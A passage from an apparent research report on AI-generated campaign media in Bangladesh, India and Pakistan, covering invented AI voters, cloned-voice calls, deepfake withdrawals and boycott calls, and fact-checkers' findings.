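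That average is probably too high for AI campaign videos in general. Facebook tends to show people posts that are already popular, so a sample from one feed will miss many of the videos that few people watched. A few videos also account for much of the total. One attack on the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) had 3.5 million views. The study is good evidence that some invented voters reached very large audiences, but it cannot show what share of political content was synthetic.

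Jamaat's supporters seem to have started the trend. Jamaat is a conservative Islamist party, and its opponents still criticise it for its role in the 1971 war of independence. The invented supporters included Hindu women, professionals, day labourers and a man wearing a style of coat associated with the Awami League. Toma thinks the aim was to present Jamaat as acceptable to every part of society.

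The BNP's supporters answered within a couple of days, and supporters of the National Citizen Party and the Awami League soon joined in. Some Awami League pages reposted other people's clips attacking the BNP or Jamaat, which made it harder to trace who had made them. The characters in the clips made factual claims as well as giving opinions. One said that the BNP had already murdered more than 150 people, a claim for which Dismislab found no credible evidence.

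Toma used a watermark to trace many of the clips to a Facebook page called Jamaat Shibir Supporters. Its operators confirmed that they used Veo 3 and said that activists had started the campaign without central direction. Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, the party's head of publicity, also denied that the campaign was organised, and attributed the videos to supporters and "local media cells". Ishaq Khondoker, a member of Jamaat's central council who expected to stand for parliament, shared several on his own page. Pages that presented themselves as news outlets also shared several, adding their own logos. The party could benefit from the videos without having to answer for them. Zubair said it planned to use AI officially later.

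### The campaign of January 2026

By January 2026, a month before the vote, the format had become routine. In another Dismislab study, *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Islam and Abrar followed 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, along with their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They collected more than 800 AI videos in the first 15 days of January, counting copies posted on different platforms. Because they chose pages that posted AI videos, the count doesn't measure how common such videos were on Facebook. It also includes some videos that had nothing to do with the election.

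The two studies recorded whether each video carried an AI label:

| Platform | Labelled in June 2025 (Toma) | Labelled in January 2026 (Islam and Abrar) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0 of 70 | about 40 per cent of 576 |
| TikTok | 17 of 26 | 0 of 50 |
| YouTube | not studied | 10 of 181 |

The table does not prove that Facebook improved or that TikTok got worse. The January TikTok videos all came from two accounts, while Toma had found the earlier ones with keyword searches. The 40 per cent on Facebook overstates how many viewers saw a label, because labels appeared only in the main app, not on computers or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app.

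The most successful page was Uttorbongo Television. *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026) recounts its history, drawing on a separate Dismislab investigation. The page began in 2021 as Human Help and changed its name three times. Seven administrators ran it from Bangladesh, and it had more than 90,000 followers. In December 2025, around the time the authorities announced the election schedule, the administrators began posting videos of AI-generated voters. Dismislab identified 35 of them. The most popular, a 28-second video of a fruit seller criticising the BNP, had more than 8 million views.

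On 8 January 2026 the same page posted a video of an older man saying that "we Hindus" will vote for the scales and reject the BNP. It drew more than 1.6 million views. One comment read "Right, uncle. Well said", according to Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh's politics*. Such comments suggest that some viewers believed the man was real, but they are weak evidence of how many did. In *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, written for The Daily Star, Bubun and Ayon (2026) examined the replies to a similar video. They thought many of the replies came from bots, and other users had pointed out that the video was AI-generated.

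Opponents of Jamaat also invented Hindu voters. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked a video of a Hindu woman alleging that Hindus had been told to vote for Jamaat or face exile (Digital Journal, 2026). The two videos gave opposite accounts of the Hindu minority, and the speakers in both were invented.

Other characters gave parties the apparent backing of the state. *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives* (Raso, 2026), a Dismislab review of fact-checks, includes an AI-made army officer asking for votes for Jamaat. One video of a man in army uniform urging support for a party had more than a million views, 89,000 reactions and 26,000 shares, according to Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. The army warned the public about such videos on 14 January, but this one was still online four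 days later. The army issued another warning on 1 December 2026, long after the election, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (2026).

Many invented officials attracted little attention. Tabassum's *Viral police officer's statement about election survey is AI-generated* examines a video in which a police officer cites a survey giving Jamaat 190 seats and the BNP 40. The Facebook copy had 783 views when Tabassum wrote about it. The BNP later won the election easily.

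Bubun and Ayon found that engagement was similarly uneven across a larger set. They watched 615 Facebook pages, profiles and groups that they thought likely to spread harmful content, and identified 97 AI-made items from 19 of them in the month to 14 January. These items drew 1.6 million likes, comments and shares within a day of posting, about 64 per cent of them on fourteen videos from Uttorbongo Television. Pro-Jamaat accounts posted 50 of the items, pro-BNP accounts 30 and pro-Awami League accounts 17, but the pro-Awami League items drew under 1 per cent of the engagement. It was still difficult to find an audience for invented voters even though anyone could easily make them, much as the sceptics had argued in 2023.

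Uttorbongo Television's operators denied any political ties and told The Daily Star that they wanted to present the "truth" to society, but they avoided the question of whether their videos were misleading. Another administrator, who ran three of the 21 pages in the study, told Islam and Abrar that the aim was to see an Islamic party in power. This administrator denied having a direct financial motive but acknowledged that the pages earned money. Neither investigation showed that a party paid for the videos, and political conviction and advertising income would be enough to explain them.

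A similar character later appeared in India, before the 2026 election in the state of Assam. BOOM's *The Reel Election* (2026) describes an AI-generated young Assamese woman whose vlog-style videos mixed cultural pride with political messages.

### What an invented voter fakes

An AI label would have made little difference to Prabowo's cartoon. Viewers could see that it was a drawing, and it showed a real candidate whose record they could look up. The same label on the fruit seller video would remove most of the reason to listen to him, because the video is persuasive only if viewers believe that a real fruit seller is fed up with the BNP.

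Invented voters give false evidence about what other people think. Someone worried about Jamaat's attitude to minorities might reasonably be reassured to hear that Hindus trust it, and someone who doesn't want to waste a vote might want to know how popular the party is. Islam and Abrar describe a video in which a supposed journalist asks seven people about their choice, and five favour Jamaat while two support the BNP. The video is in effect a fabricated opinion poll, and the two BNP voters make it more believable.

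Advertisers have long hired actors to play satisfied customers. Tropa Majumdar, an academic who also runs an advertising agency, told Toma that synthetic people may be acceptable in product marketing but falsely imply real support in political advertising. Viewers expect actors in a commercial, including one about free milk, but a street interview is persuasive because the speaker is supposed to be an unscripted passer-by. Without AI, a party that wanted a Hindu actor to praise Jamaat in a fake interview would have to find one willing to be recognised by the neighbours, whereas Veo 3 can generate the interview from a one-sentence description.

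An invented voter, such as a fruit seller, is also harder to expose than a forged politician because there is no real person to deny having said the words. Dismislab had to look for errors in the images, and found shop signs with letters that formed no Bangla words and a three-wheeler that changed shape in the background. It also checked for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, and detected it in several of the videos. This check works only on videos made with Google's tools or others that add the same watermark.

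Many definitions of a deepfake exclude these characters. The usual definition requires a real person, and Toma uses it to distinguish the Bangladeshi videos from deepfakes. Waty and colleagues describe deepfake videos as ones that replace a person's face or voice, but an invented voter has no original face to replace. The European Union's AI Act covers synthetic content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A video of an invented man and market might fall outside that definition too, unless a regulator decides that the market sufficiently resembles a real one. The four-part scheme of Daepp and colleagues doesn't cover invented voters either, because it classifies portrayals of politicians.

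The term "soft fake" doesn't quite fit these videos either. Rumman Chowdhury, who popularised it, defined it as media doctored to make a candidate more appealing, and many of these videos show no candidate. When Dismislab sent her samples, she placed them in a "middle ground" and said they might be more dangerous than the deepfakes people imagine, because viewers are less on guard. Her explanation is plausible, but she offered no measurement to support it.

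Context's definition does include the invented voter, because the test is whether the maker presents the content as authentic. Bangladesh's election code similarly restricts misleading AI content whether or not it copies a real person. The closest older idea is astroturfing, or disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support. Daepp and colleagues had already found people doing this with AI-written posts, and Veo 3 videos added faces and voices.

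A video from Uttorbongo Television shows why testing for impersonation is a poor way to judge harm. In it, a woman with one arm says that BNP leaders took her money for a disability allowance card that they never delivered. Prothom Alo found that she closely resembled Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. The resemblance may make the video a deepfake, and it wrongs Rikta. But the accusation against the BNP would have been just as false, and probably just as damaging, if the woman had resembled no real person.

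## Case reports: cloned-voice calls and personalised messages in India

Indian campaigns also used voice clones to phone voters. With a politician's consent, a campaign could call hundreds of thousands of people in that politician's cloned voice and greet each one by name. These calls leave less of a public trace than the videos from Indonesia and Bangladesh, because only the person who answers hears them. Most of the information about the calls comes from the companies that sell them.

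### From the recording to the voter's phone

WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) describes the deepfake maker Jadoun recording Shakti Singh Rathore in front of a green screen in Ajmer, Rajasthan, in April 2024. Rathore was one of more than 18 million BJP volunteers, and his job was to remind people of the pensions, cooking gas and cash payments they had received from the government. Visiting them all would have taken months, so Jadoun planned to reach 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer in Rathore's voice.

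The recording took about 15 minutes. Jadoun asked questions about election issues and told Rathore to look straight at the camera and move only his lips, because other movement would spoil the result. Jadoun only needed samples of Rathore's voice and face, so what Rathore said hardly mattered. Jadoun's company, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, also records a video in which the politician consents to the cloning, according to Harvard Political Review's *Shaping Robust AI Regulation*. His team then cleans the recordings and trains a model on them.

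The campaign also needs a list of voters. Rathore got his from SARAL, a BJP app that showed him thousands of local people who had benefited from government schemes. He said the data came "from the party", and WIRED calls the party's right to hold it a grey area. Other campaigns collect numbers in person. *Loudspeakers To Language Models* (Rizwan and Srivastava, 2025) describes party workers in the state of Bihar who gave out calendars or pamphlets with a leader's photograph in exchange for people's mobile numbers.

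Software then fills gaps in the script with each voter's name and town or neighbourhood from the list, and the voice clone reads out each completed version. An operator's system dials the numbers and plays the recordings. Calls from iToConnect, one of the larger suppliers, lasted 30 seconds. Some asked for a vote, and others only wished the voter a happy birthday or religious holiday.

Most of these calls were one-way, but some also collected answers. In Bihar, a firm called Leadtech used a synthetic voice to ask scripted survey questions, then recorded and transcribed the replies. Staff still had to review the calls because the system missed context, such as when a voter supported the BJP's ideology but was unhappy with its performance.

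### Conversations, videos and translated speeches

In a conversational call, the voter can ask questions. Software transcribes what the voter says, a language model writes a reply, and the voice clone speaks it. Jadoun tested such a system in one small area of Rajasthan. He told Outlook India he had cut the delay before each reply to about 300 milliseconds (*The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*).

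WIRED's reporters found the clone much less impressive. It paused for too long, pronounced words in an English way, gave made-up information, and at one point repeated the same phrase whatever the question. When Jadoun tried it on real voters, one call was so loud that it sounded like screaming. Firms with much larger contracts also thought the technology too unreliable for prominent politicians. These failures mean that few voters in 2024 had a real conversation with a clone, but they are a poor guide to later elections because voice agents have since improved.

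Personalised videos add lip-syncing to the same merged script, and campaigns send them through WhatsApp. Vijay Vasanth is the Congress candidate whose dead father had endorsed him in another AI video. His team also made AI video calls that appeared to show him speaking live to people in remote places he could not visit.

Everyone who speaks a language hears the same translated speech, so these speeches are not personalised. The BJP had tried translated speeches ahead of the 2020 Delhi state election, when the consultant Sagar Vishnoi used lip-syncing to show the politician Manoj Tiwari attacking his opponents in English and Haryanvi. Tiwari speaks neither language, according to WIRED. The 44-second monologue went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups with no mention of AI.

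By 2024 the party could use Bhashini, a translation system built by the Indian government. The government's Press Information Bureau says it has more than 350 AI models and datasets and has completed over 4 billion language tasks. Modi first used it at an event for Tamil visitors in Varanasi in December 2023. He asked the audience to put on earphones, and they heard the opening of his Hindi speech in Tamil as he spoke, according to The South First's *PM Modi’s speech at Kashi Tamil Sangamam translated real time using AI* (2023).

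The BJP then used the system in its campaign. Deccan Herald's *Modi’s southern sojourn gets AI push* reports that it translated Modi's rally speeches into Telugu and seven other languages, keeping his usual tone and pauses. Eight accounts on X, one for each language, carried AI-dubbed versions of his speeches, according to NDTV's *PM Modi's Speeches In 8 Languages, Dubbed By AI*. NDTV's *How BJP Is Using AI In Campaign For Lok Sabha Polls* explains that the party wanted 370 seats and needed to gain in states where it had done badly before. Many of those states are not Hindi-speaking.

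The governing party gained a campaign tool from Bhashini, a public project. Amitabh Nag, who heads Bhashini, told Analytics India Magazine that the project's approach is non-political, which may be true of the translation itself.

A personalised call is harder to check than a dubbed speech because it has no original. Modi gave the original speech in public, so anyone who knows both languages can compare it with the dubbed version. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, speaking about fake audio in general, told WIRED that investigators often have nothing to compare it against.

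### Fifty million calls

WIRED reported that campaigns made more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began in April 2024. The figure came from "one of the country's largest business messaging operators", which WIRED did not name. It is unclear whether the operator was counting calls on its own network or estimating the industry total. A company that carries such calls also has a reason to make the business sound big.

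WIRED also reported that iToConnect made 25 million personalised calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh during the two weeks "leading up to the general election". If those weeks ended when the national election opened on 19 April, the firm made about half of the 50 million calls. If they ended when the two states voted on 13 May, most of its calls were in addition to that total.

Even if every call had gone to a different person, 50 million calls would have reached fewer than one in eighteen of India's voters. The real share was probably much smaller, because some people would have received several calls and the count includes calls that nobody listened to. When Leadtech's system rang people in Bihar, 50 to 60 per cent either did not answer or hung up once they realised the caller was not human. At that rate, people would have listened to roughly 20 to 25 million of the 50 million calls. However,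 Leadtech was conducting surveys, and people may stay on the line longer when a leader's voice addresses them by name.

The figure also does not show which parties paid, the content of the calls or how many disclosed the use of AI. Later articles have repeated it without adding these details, including Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*, which used it in 2026 as a sign of the scale of automated persuasion.

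WIRED gives no source for its other headline number, a "$60 million business opportunity". Calls cannot account for most of it. Abhishek Pasupulety of iToConnect said that a human call centre costs about four rupees a call, eight times as much as AI, so an AI call would cost about half a rupee. At that price, 50 million calls would cost 25 million rupees, or about $300,000. Sumit Savara, a consultant who sold calls to a party in Rajasthan, told Outlook India that the price was about two rupees a call for a batch of 10,000. That would raise the total to $1.2 million, or 2 per cent of $60 million. Videos, songs and consultants' fees might account for some of the rest, or the figure may describe what sellers hoped to earn.

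Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, gives a similar estimate of more than $50 million for all AI-generated campaign material, also without a source. Shukla cites a forecast of $16 billion for total election spending, so on either estimate AI accounted for less than 0.5% of spending.

### What a call costs

Harvard Political Review reports that a politician can send personalised calls or videos to 10 million people for 5 million rupees (50 lakh), while an in-person rally would cost 50 million rupees (five crore), ten times as much. At that price, the messages cost half a rupee per person.

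Both prices seem to come from the sellers, since the article's account of the business relies on Jadoun and Vishnoi. The five-rupee figure also assumes that five crore rupees buys an audience of 10 million, which no single rally could attract. At the quoted price, a rally the size of the DMK's youth conference, which drew 500,000 people, would cost 100 rupees a head, making the calls look even cheaper. But someone who spends an afternoon at a rally has far more contact with the party than someone who hears a 30-second recording or doesn't answer the call.

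The call centre is a better comparison because it also reaches people by phone. AI is cheaper than a call centre too, but mostly for large campaigns. Polymath charged 60,000 rupees for an audio clone, which adds six rupees per call over 10,000 calls, more than the full price of a human call. Over 10 million calls, it adds less than one hundredth of a rupee per call. Ordinary recorded calls, which use a real voice and no names, cost less than either AI or human calls. The clone lets a campaign address voters by name in the politician's voice, which one provider told WIRED keeps people on the line for longer.

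### The firms and the work they refused

Jadoun learned face-swapping during the Covid-19 lockdowns and built an Instagram following with clips that put actors into other people's films. By the spring of 2024, Polymath had nine staff and had earned $55,000 from five election campaigns. It worked for rival parties, and its clients included the chief minister of Sikkim. A few hours after Rathore's session, a young Congress politician came to record his voice and face for holiday greetings.

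Other firms were less strict about consent. IndiaSpeaks Research Lab, in Tamil Nadu, called voters using a clone of Jayalalithaa's voice, with permission from her party but not from her family. In another state, someone made hundreds of thousands of calls in which a clone of Modi's voice, made from speeches online, endorsed a local candidate. WIRED does not report whether Modi consented.

Jadoun often talked about the work he turned down, but his numbers vary. He told WIRED that he had received more than 250 messages asking for unauthorised deepfakes of opponents. Harvard Political Review gives 250 as the total number of requests during the election season, most of them meant to insult the opposition. In a Sky News interview carried by Newsio, he said that 45 to 50 per cent of requests were unethical. Some clients wanted a rival's face in a compromising video, and others wanted a clone of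 the rival saying things he never said. Nobody has checked these figures, and a reputation for refusing such work is good for business. Still, in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024), Jadoun said he stopped taking political projects after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for, which would have cost him money.

He also signed an "Ethical A.I. coalition manifesto" with Senthil Nayagam, who made the synthetic Karunanidhi, and another start-up. They promised to protect personal data and not to create harmful content. Such promises do little to limit supply. Jadoun told Rebelo that a website will clone ten voices for under five dollars, so a party that wants to fake a recording of a rival doesn't need to ask a company.

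### State elections in 2025 and 2026

Bihar, which has nearly 75 million voters, held a state election in November 2025. In August of that year, Rizwan and Srivastava found that a consultancy called Political Hub was making AI videos of Modi speaking local dialects and sending them directly to people on WhatsApp. Its director, Raj Abhishek, said the cost of a WhatsApp message had fallen from 0.80 rupees to 0.06. The videos carried no watermark, and he acknowledged that voters often could not tell them from real speeches. He also said that similar messages had created an "emotional bond" in Jharkhand and that the BJP had gained where they were sent, but he offered no comparison with places that had not received them.

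After the vote, *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India*, Briefly's digest of an article by the news site Rest of World, quoted a description of dialect voice cloning as the "most demanded product". According to *Manufacturing Reality*, campaigns also ran chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram that answered voters' questions, even during the period before polling when campaigning is illegal. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, sees this as continuing the automated outreach of 2024 and considers its power to persuade still unclear.

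Nobody seems to have published a count of calls for these elections to compare with the 50 million. Campaigns also still used human callers in some places. Before Tamil Nadu voted in 2026, The Federal reported that the BJP had set up a call centre there whose staff spoke to about 700 people a day.

### Who the voter thinks is calling

Some voters believed that the politician had called them. Before state elections in 2023, iToConnect made 20 million calls in Telugu for 15 politicians. Pasupulety said that people came to party offices, delighted that the candidate had called and used their name, and that puzzled party workers phoned his company to ask what was going on. He offered this as proof that the calls worked, but he gave no numbers. With 20 million calls, a few dozen such visitors would be enough to give rise to this account.

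Kumar Singh, a 28-year-old voter in Bihar, gave a similar account. He said AI content had convinced people in his home and neighbourhood that candidates were campaigning in the area when they were not, according to NextDraft's *You'll Come Around*, which quotes the Rest of World article.

The argument for these messages is that they reach people whom campaigns usually neglect. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* argues that Indian campaigns mostly used AI constructively and that the technology was a net positive for democracy. A Telugu speaker who hears Modi's speech in Telugu can judge it without relying on a summary. Savara pointed out that many people in remote areas have phones but are not on social media. Turnout fell from about 67 per cent in 2019 to about 66 per cent in 2024, so Harvard Political Review goes too far when it credits AI with raising it.

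Eurac Research's *Simulated Inclusion* argues that hearing a leader in one's own dialect can feel like taking part in politics without giving the listener any more say or any way to hold the leader to account. This is especially true of a one-way call, since the voter cannot reply and the politician may not know it took place.

The benefit of reaching voters in their own language is also easier to separate from the risk of deception than the sellers suggest. A dubbed speech still informs listeners if it opens by saying it is a translation. Greeting a voter by name on a call adds nothing about policy, but it gives the impression that an important person called them personally. For most of the people Jadoun's clone of Rathore was meant to reach, that impression would be false. As Gregory put it, "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception." He also thought that familiarity matters,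 since people already know that a letter with their name on it may have come from a machine. Voters may learn the same about calls, but the calls will then presumably lose some of their appeal.

Polymath puts a watermark on its videos, but a phone call cannot display one. Jadoun told Outlook India that the only option is a message at the start saying the call is AI-generated. The magazine doubted that this would help rural voters who had never heard of voice cloning. A plainer message, such as "this is a recording, and the minister is not on the line", might work better, but it would defeat much of the purpose of addressing voters by name.

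In the United States, such calls generally require the recipient's consent. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. On 8 February, the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Existing rules under the Act therefore apply, and callers need "prior express consent from the called party", in the words of the ruling quoted in Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) notes that the law also has exceptions. The FCC's announcement described AI-generated voices in robocalls as illegal, but JD Supra points out that the ruling does not ban them all.

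Under the American rule, Jadoun would have needed permission from each of the 300,000 people on Rathore's list, but the only consent he recorded was Rathore's. In Bihar, Leadtech's Vivek Singh Baghri admitted that campaigns defined consent loosely when they collected phone numbers, and someone who gives a number in return for a calendar has hardly agreed to calls from a cloned voice. A similar rule in India would stop many of these calls, including honest ones in a dialect that no national leader speaks. It would do less for people who had agreed to receive calls, because they could still mistake the clone for the politician.

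## Case reports: fabrications meant to deceive, and real recordings called fake

Indian candidates agreed to have their voices cloned, but other people cloned politicians and actors without permission and passed off the results as genuine. Fact-checkers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh documented several of these deepfakes in detail. Politicians and officials also dismissed damaging recordings and photographs as fakes, though some were real.

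### Two film stars and a resignation

In April 2024, as India began voting, two video clips of 30 and 41 seconds appeared to show the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh saying that Modi had broken campaign promises and neglected the economy. Both clips ended with the Congress party's symbol and slogan. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) reports that Singh praised Modi in the original video, and that somebody later added a cloned voice.

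The clips drew more than half a million views in about a week, according to the Reuters report *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*, by Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya. Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson, had 16,000 followers on X, but her post of the Singh video drew 438,000 views in three days, probably most of the total. Paul knew X had marked the video as "manipulated media". She told Reuters she had taken the man for a lookalike when she posted it, and that she didn't want to delete it because "it has creativity for sure". The post disappeared hours after Reuters asked the party about it.

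Both actors said the videos were fake, and at least eight fact-checking websites agreed. Aamir Khan filed a police complaint against unnamed persons for impersonation and cheating. Two officers on the case said they had stayed up until 2 a.m. checking that copies were gone, but Kalra and colleagues still found at least 14 on X the next day. They could not establish who had made the videos. Most Indians voted after the denials and so had time to hear them.

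Another fake that month showed Rahul Gandhi, the best-known Congress leader, resigning from his party. *AI Voice Clone Video Of Rahul Gandhi’s Resignation Viral Online* (Hazel Gandhi, 2024) explained that the maker laid a cloned voice over footage of him filing his nomination papers in Kerala. The voice says that he can no longer pretend to be Hindu, that Modi is sending corrupt people like him to jail, and that he is going to his maternal grandfather's house in Italy. An Instagram post quoted by NewsMobile (2024) asked whether he was really resigning and added a hashtag for BJP membership, though the clip sounds like an opponent's joke.

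Pasricha (2024), in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*, wrote that the clip spread widely on social media, but gave no view count. The Quint ran the audio through two detection tools, which gave likelihoods of 58 and 96 per cent that it was AI-generated. The original footage, which NewsMobile found with a reverse image search, was much better evidence because it showed the man entering an election, not leaving a party.

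### A photograph after a shooting

On 12 December 2025, two months before Bangladesh's election, masked gunmen in Dhaka shot Sharif Osman Hadi, a student leader who planned to stand for parliament as an independent. His killing set off violent protests, including arson attacks on the offices of two media organisations, according to International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2025).

Two days after the shooting, an image began to circulate that showed Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union, having tea with the suspected gunman, Faisal Karim Masud. The fact-checking organisation FactWatch found that the whole image was AI-generated, as DigiBanglaTech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025) reported on 15 December. Islam's *Photo showing Juma with Osman Hadi murder suspect is AI‑generated* describes another AI image, of the suspect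 with a different student leader.

Other people made the same accusation against Kayem without an AI photograph, by forging *photocards*. Bangladeshi news outlets post these graphics on Facebook, with a headline, a picture and the outlet's logo. One fake card in the name of BBC Bangla claimed that Shibir, the student wing of Jamaat-e-Islami, had attacked Hadi so that Kayem could be nominated. Another, in the name of the newspaper Amar Desh, claimed that Kayem's number was in the attacker's phone records.

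A third fake card falsely quoted Dhaka's police commissioner as linking the attackers to Jamaat and Shibir. Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, a senior leader of the rival BNP, repeated the claim at a public event, then expressed regret for an "unintentional mistake". Afreen, in *Fake photocard quotes DMP Commissioner, falsely links BNP leader Mirza Abbas*, debunked another card, which quoted the commissioner as blaming a BNP leader.

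Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) says the tea photograph would "majorly influence" the election, but gives no view count or other evidence. FactWatch exposed the image within a day or so, leaving eight weeks for voters to hear that it was fake. Any effect it had would also be hard to separate from that of the forged cards. The case better shows how quickly people can now illustrate a rumour. Even professional editors were fooled by an AI-generated image. Tabassum found that when police in India arrested Masud in March 2026, two Bangladeshi dailies illustrated the news with a fabricated picture of him in custody.

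### False withdrawals and boycott calls

Facebook videos showed two independent candidates in Bangladesh's January 2024 election, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, announcing that they had withdrawn. BOOM dates both videos to the eve of the vote, while Raso, in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, says the Nigar video circulated on polling day.

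The Nigar video was crude. Its maker animated a still photograph from her Facebook profile and added a computer-generated voice that didn't sound like her or match her lip movements. The caption said she was withdrawing out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asking her supporters to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. The story was believable because the ruling Awami League had withdrawn its own candidate from the seat under a deal with the Jatiya Party. Comments such as "Good initiative taken" suggest some viewers believed it.

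Aman (2024), in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, found that the two videos had very similar wording and that the Facebook pages spreading them, Gaibandha Gazette and Bornil Bogura, had launched on the same day. This suggests a single operation, but nobody has shown who ran it.

Nigar won anyway. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, so the seat could have been decided by about 1,500 of her supporters switching to the winner. Hers is one of the few cases in the region where a deepfake could plausibly have changed a result. But there is no count of how many people saw or believed the video, and Begum also complained that a fake Facebook account was spreading the same story. BOOM thought the effect might be impossible to establish.

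In Pakistan the false message was a boycott. On 7 February 2024, the day before the vote, several clips appeared in which politicians from Imran Khan's party, the PTI, seemed to tell supporters to stay at home. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check examined three of them:

| Speaker | The fake | Views on X | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran Khan, in jail | Audio announcing that the party had lost hope of justice and would boycott | 172,200 | The party's denial the same day |
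| Basharat Raja, a candidate | His real campaign video with a false ending | Nearly 130,000 | The original, posted on 1 February, and his own denial |
| Yasmin Rashid, a candidate in police custody | A 25-second video with odd lip movements | More than 143,000 | A 2023 interview in which her voice sounds different, and the party's denial |

The Raja figure comes from an AFP report in The Express Tribune, while Soch Fact Check (2024) recorded 62,000 views on one post. Together the three clips had roughly 445,000 views, or one for every 290 registered voters, not counting views on Facebook and WhatsApp. Goel (2024) debunked another clip with a fake voiceover of the party's senior vice-president, and Samaa TV reported a deepfake of Khan's legal spokesman. False boycott claims also targeted Nawaz Sharif's party, not only the PTI.

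The Khan audio was the hardest to test. Soch Fact Check (2024) could not independently investigate it and called it only "likely" AI-generated. For *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, Hazel Gandhi (2024) ran it through a detector that gave a 59 per cent chance of AI, only slightly above even odds.

A better detector would not have helped much, because the PTI was also publishing messages in Khan's cloned voice, including several on his X account before the vote. A tool that correctly identified the boycott audio as synthetic would also have flagged the party's approved messages, so listeners had to rely on which account had posted a clip. The party seems to have understood this problem, because on 7 February Khan's account posted a real video, recorded before his arrest, in which he asked people to vote and bring everyone they knew.

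A false withdrawal or boycott call can keep a candidate's loyal supporters from voting by convincing them that a vote would be wasted or disloyal. It does not have to lower their opinion of the candidate, as a smear does, and loyal supporters are the voters least likely to believe a smear. It also needs to be believed only until the polls close. Hazel Gandhi's fact-check of the Khan audio and Goel's of the vice-president's video are both dated 9 February, the day after the vote, which was too late to inform voters.

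However, a false withdrawal is unusually easy to refute if the candidate can say "I am still standing" and supporters hear it in time. The PTI had a national following and issued its denial within hours, though the polling-day shutdown of mobile service would have made it harder for people to check a rumour on their way to vote. Nigar, by contrast, had two Facebook pages with about 4,000 and 6,500 likes. Independents and other local candidates seem much more exposed than party leaders, and their contests are also the ones that a few thousand votes can decide.

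Smears can be timed the same way. At 10.58 p.m. on 19 November 2024, hours before voting in Maharashtra's state election, the BJP's official X account began posting four audio clips of supposed conversations about bitcoin fraud, according to The News Minute's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule, Patole, alleges poll fraud*. Unlike the anonymous pages in Bangladesh, this account belonged to India's governing party. In one clip, a voice resembling opposition politician Supriya Sule's tells an associate to cash out the bitcoins because the election will need "substantial funds", and not to worry about inquiries, Logically Facts reported. A BJP spokesman promoted the clips at a press conference on the morning of the vote. BOOM's tests found that at least three of the four were AI voice clones.

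### Cheapfakes that did the same work

Forgers in Bangladesh also used cheapfakes, which need no AI, to claim falsely that candidates had withdrawn. In January 2024, Aman found one such claim on a fake photocard in a television channel's name and another on a fake account in a candidate's name. In a third case, a candidate said that hackers had posted the news from his real account.

By the February 2026 election, anyone could make a realistic video, but the methods of deception had hardly changed. Jamaat's leader called the eve of the vote "Lailatul Gujob", the night of rumours. Rahman's *Night of rumours* names eight candidates whom posts falsely described as withdrawing, but mentions an AI-generated video in only one case. That video appeared to show an independent in Narayanganj-2 withdrawing in favour of the BNP's candidate. A Facebook group later claimed that the BNP's candidate had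 withdrawn in favour of the independent.

Most of the other claims were plain text or forged photocards. One video showed a Jamaat leader asking for votes for the BNP. It was genuine but came from an earlier election, when the two parties were allies. Several candidates went live on Facebook or held press conferences to say they were still running.

A deepfake would have added little to most of these claims. It takes only one sentence to say that a candidate has withdrawn, and a newspaper's logo makes that about as believable as the candidate's face would. Voters also had good reason to expect late withdrawals. In Chattogram-8, Jamaat was backing an ally's candidate although its own candidate had failed to withdraw his nomination, so a rumour that one of them had now withdrawn was quite plausible.

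One of the biggest rows in India's 2024 election was over a fake video of Amit Shah, the home minister, seeming to say that the BJP would scrap quotas for disadvantaged castes. It was made from old footage with basic editing tools, according to Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024). Another edited clip appeared to show Modi asking people to vote for a rival party. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News told Context that he had hardly seen any deepfake videos spreading misinformation. He said people recognise a deepfake of a dead leader as propaganda, but are more likely to believe a real video with a false label. He also thought the alarm about deepfakes had led platforms to spend money on the wrong problem.

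Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, whose team built deepfake detectors, told Rebelo that they had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes in three months but received about 800 to 1,000. He attributed the low number to poor tools for Hindi and other Indian languages, so he did not expect it to last.

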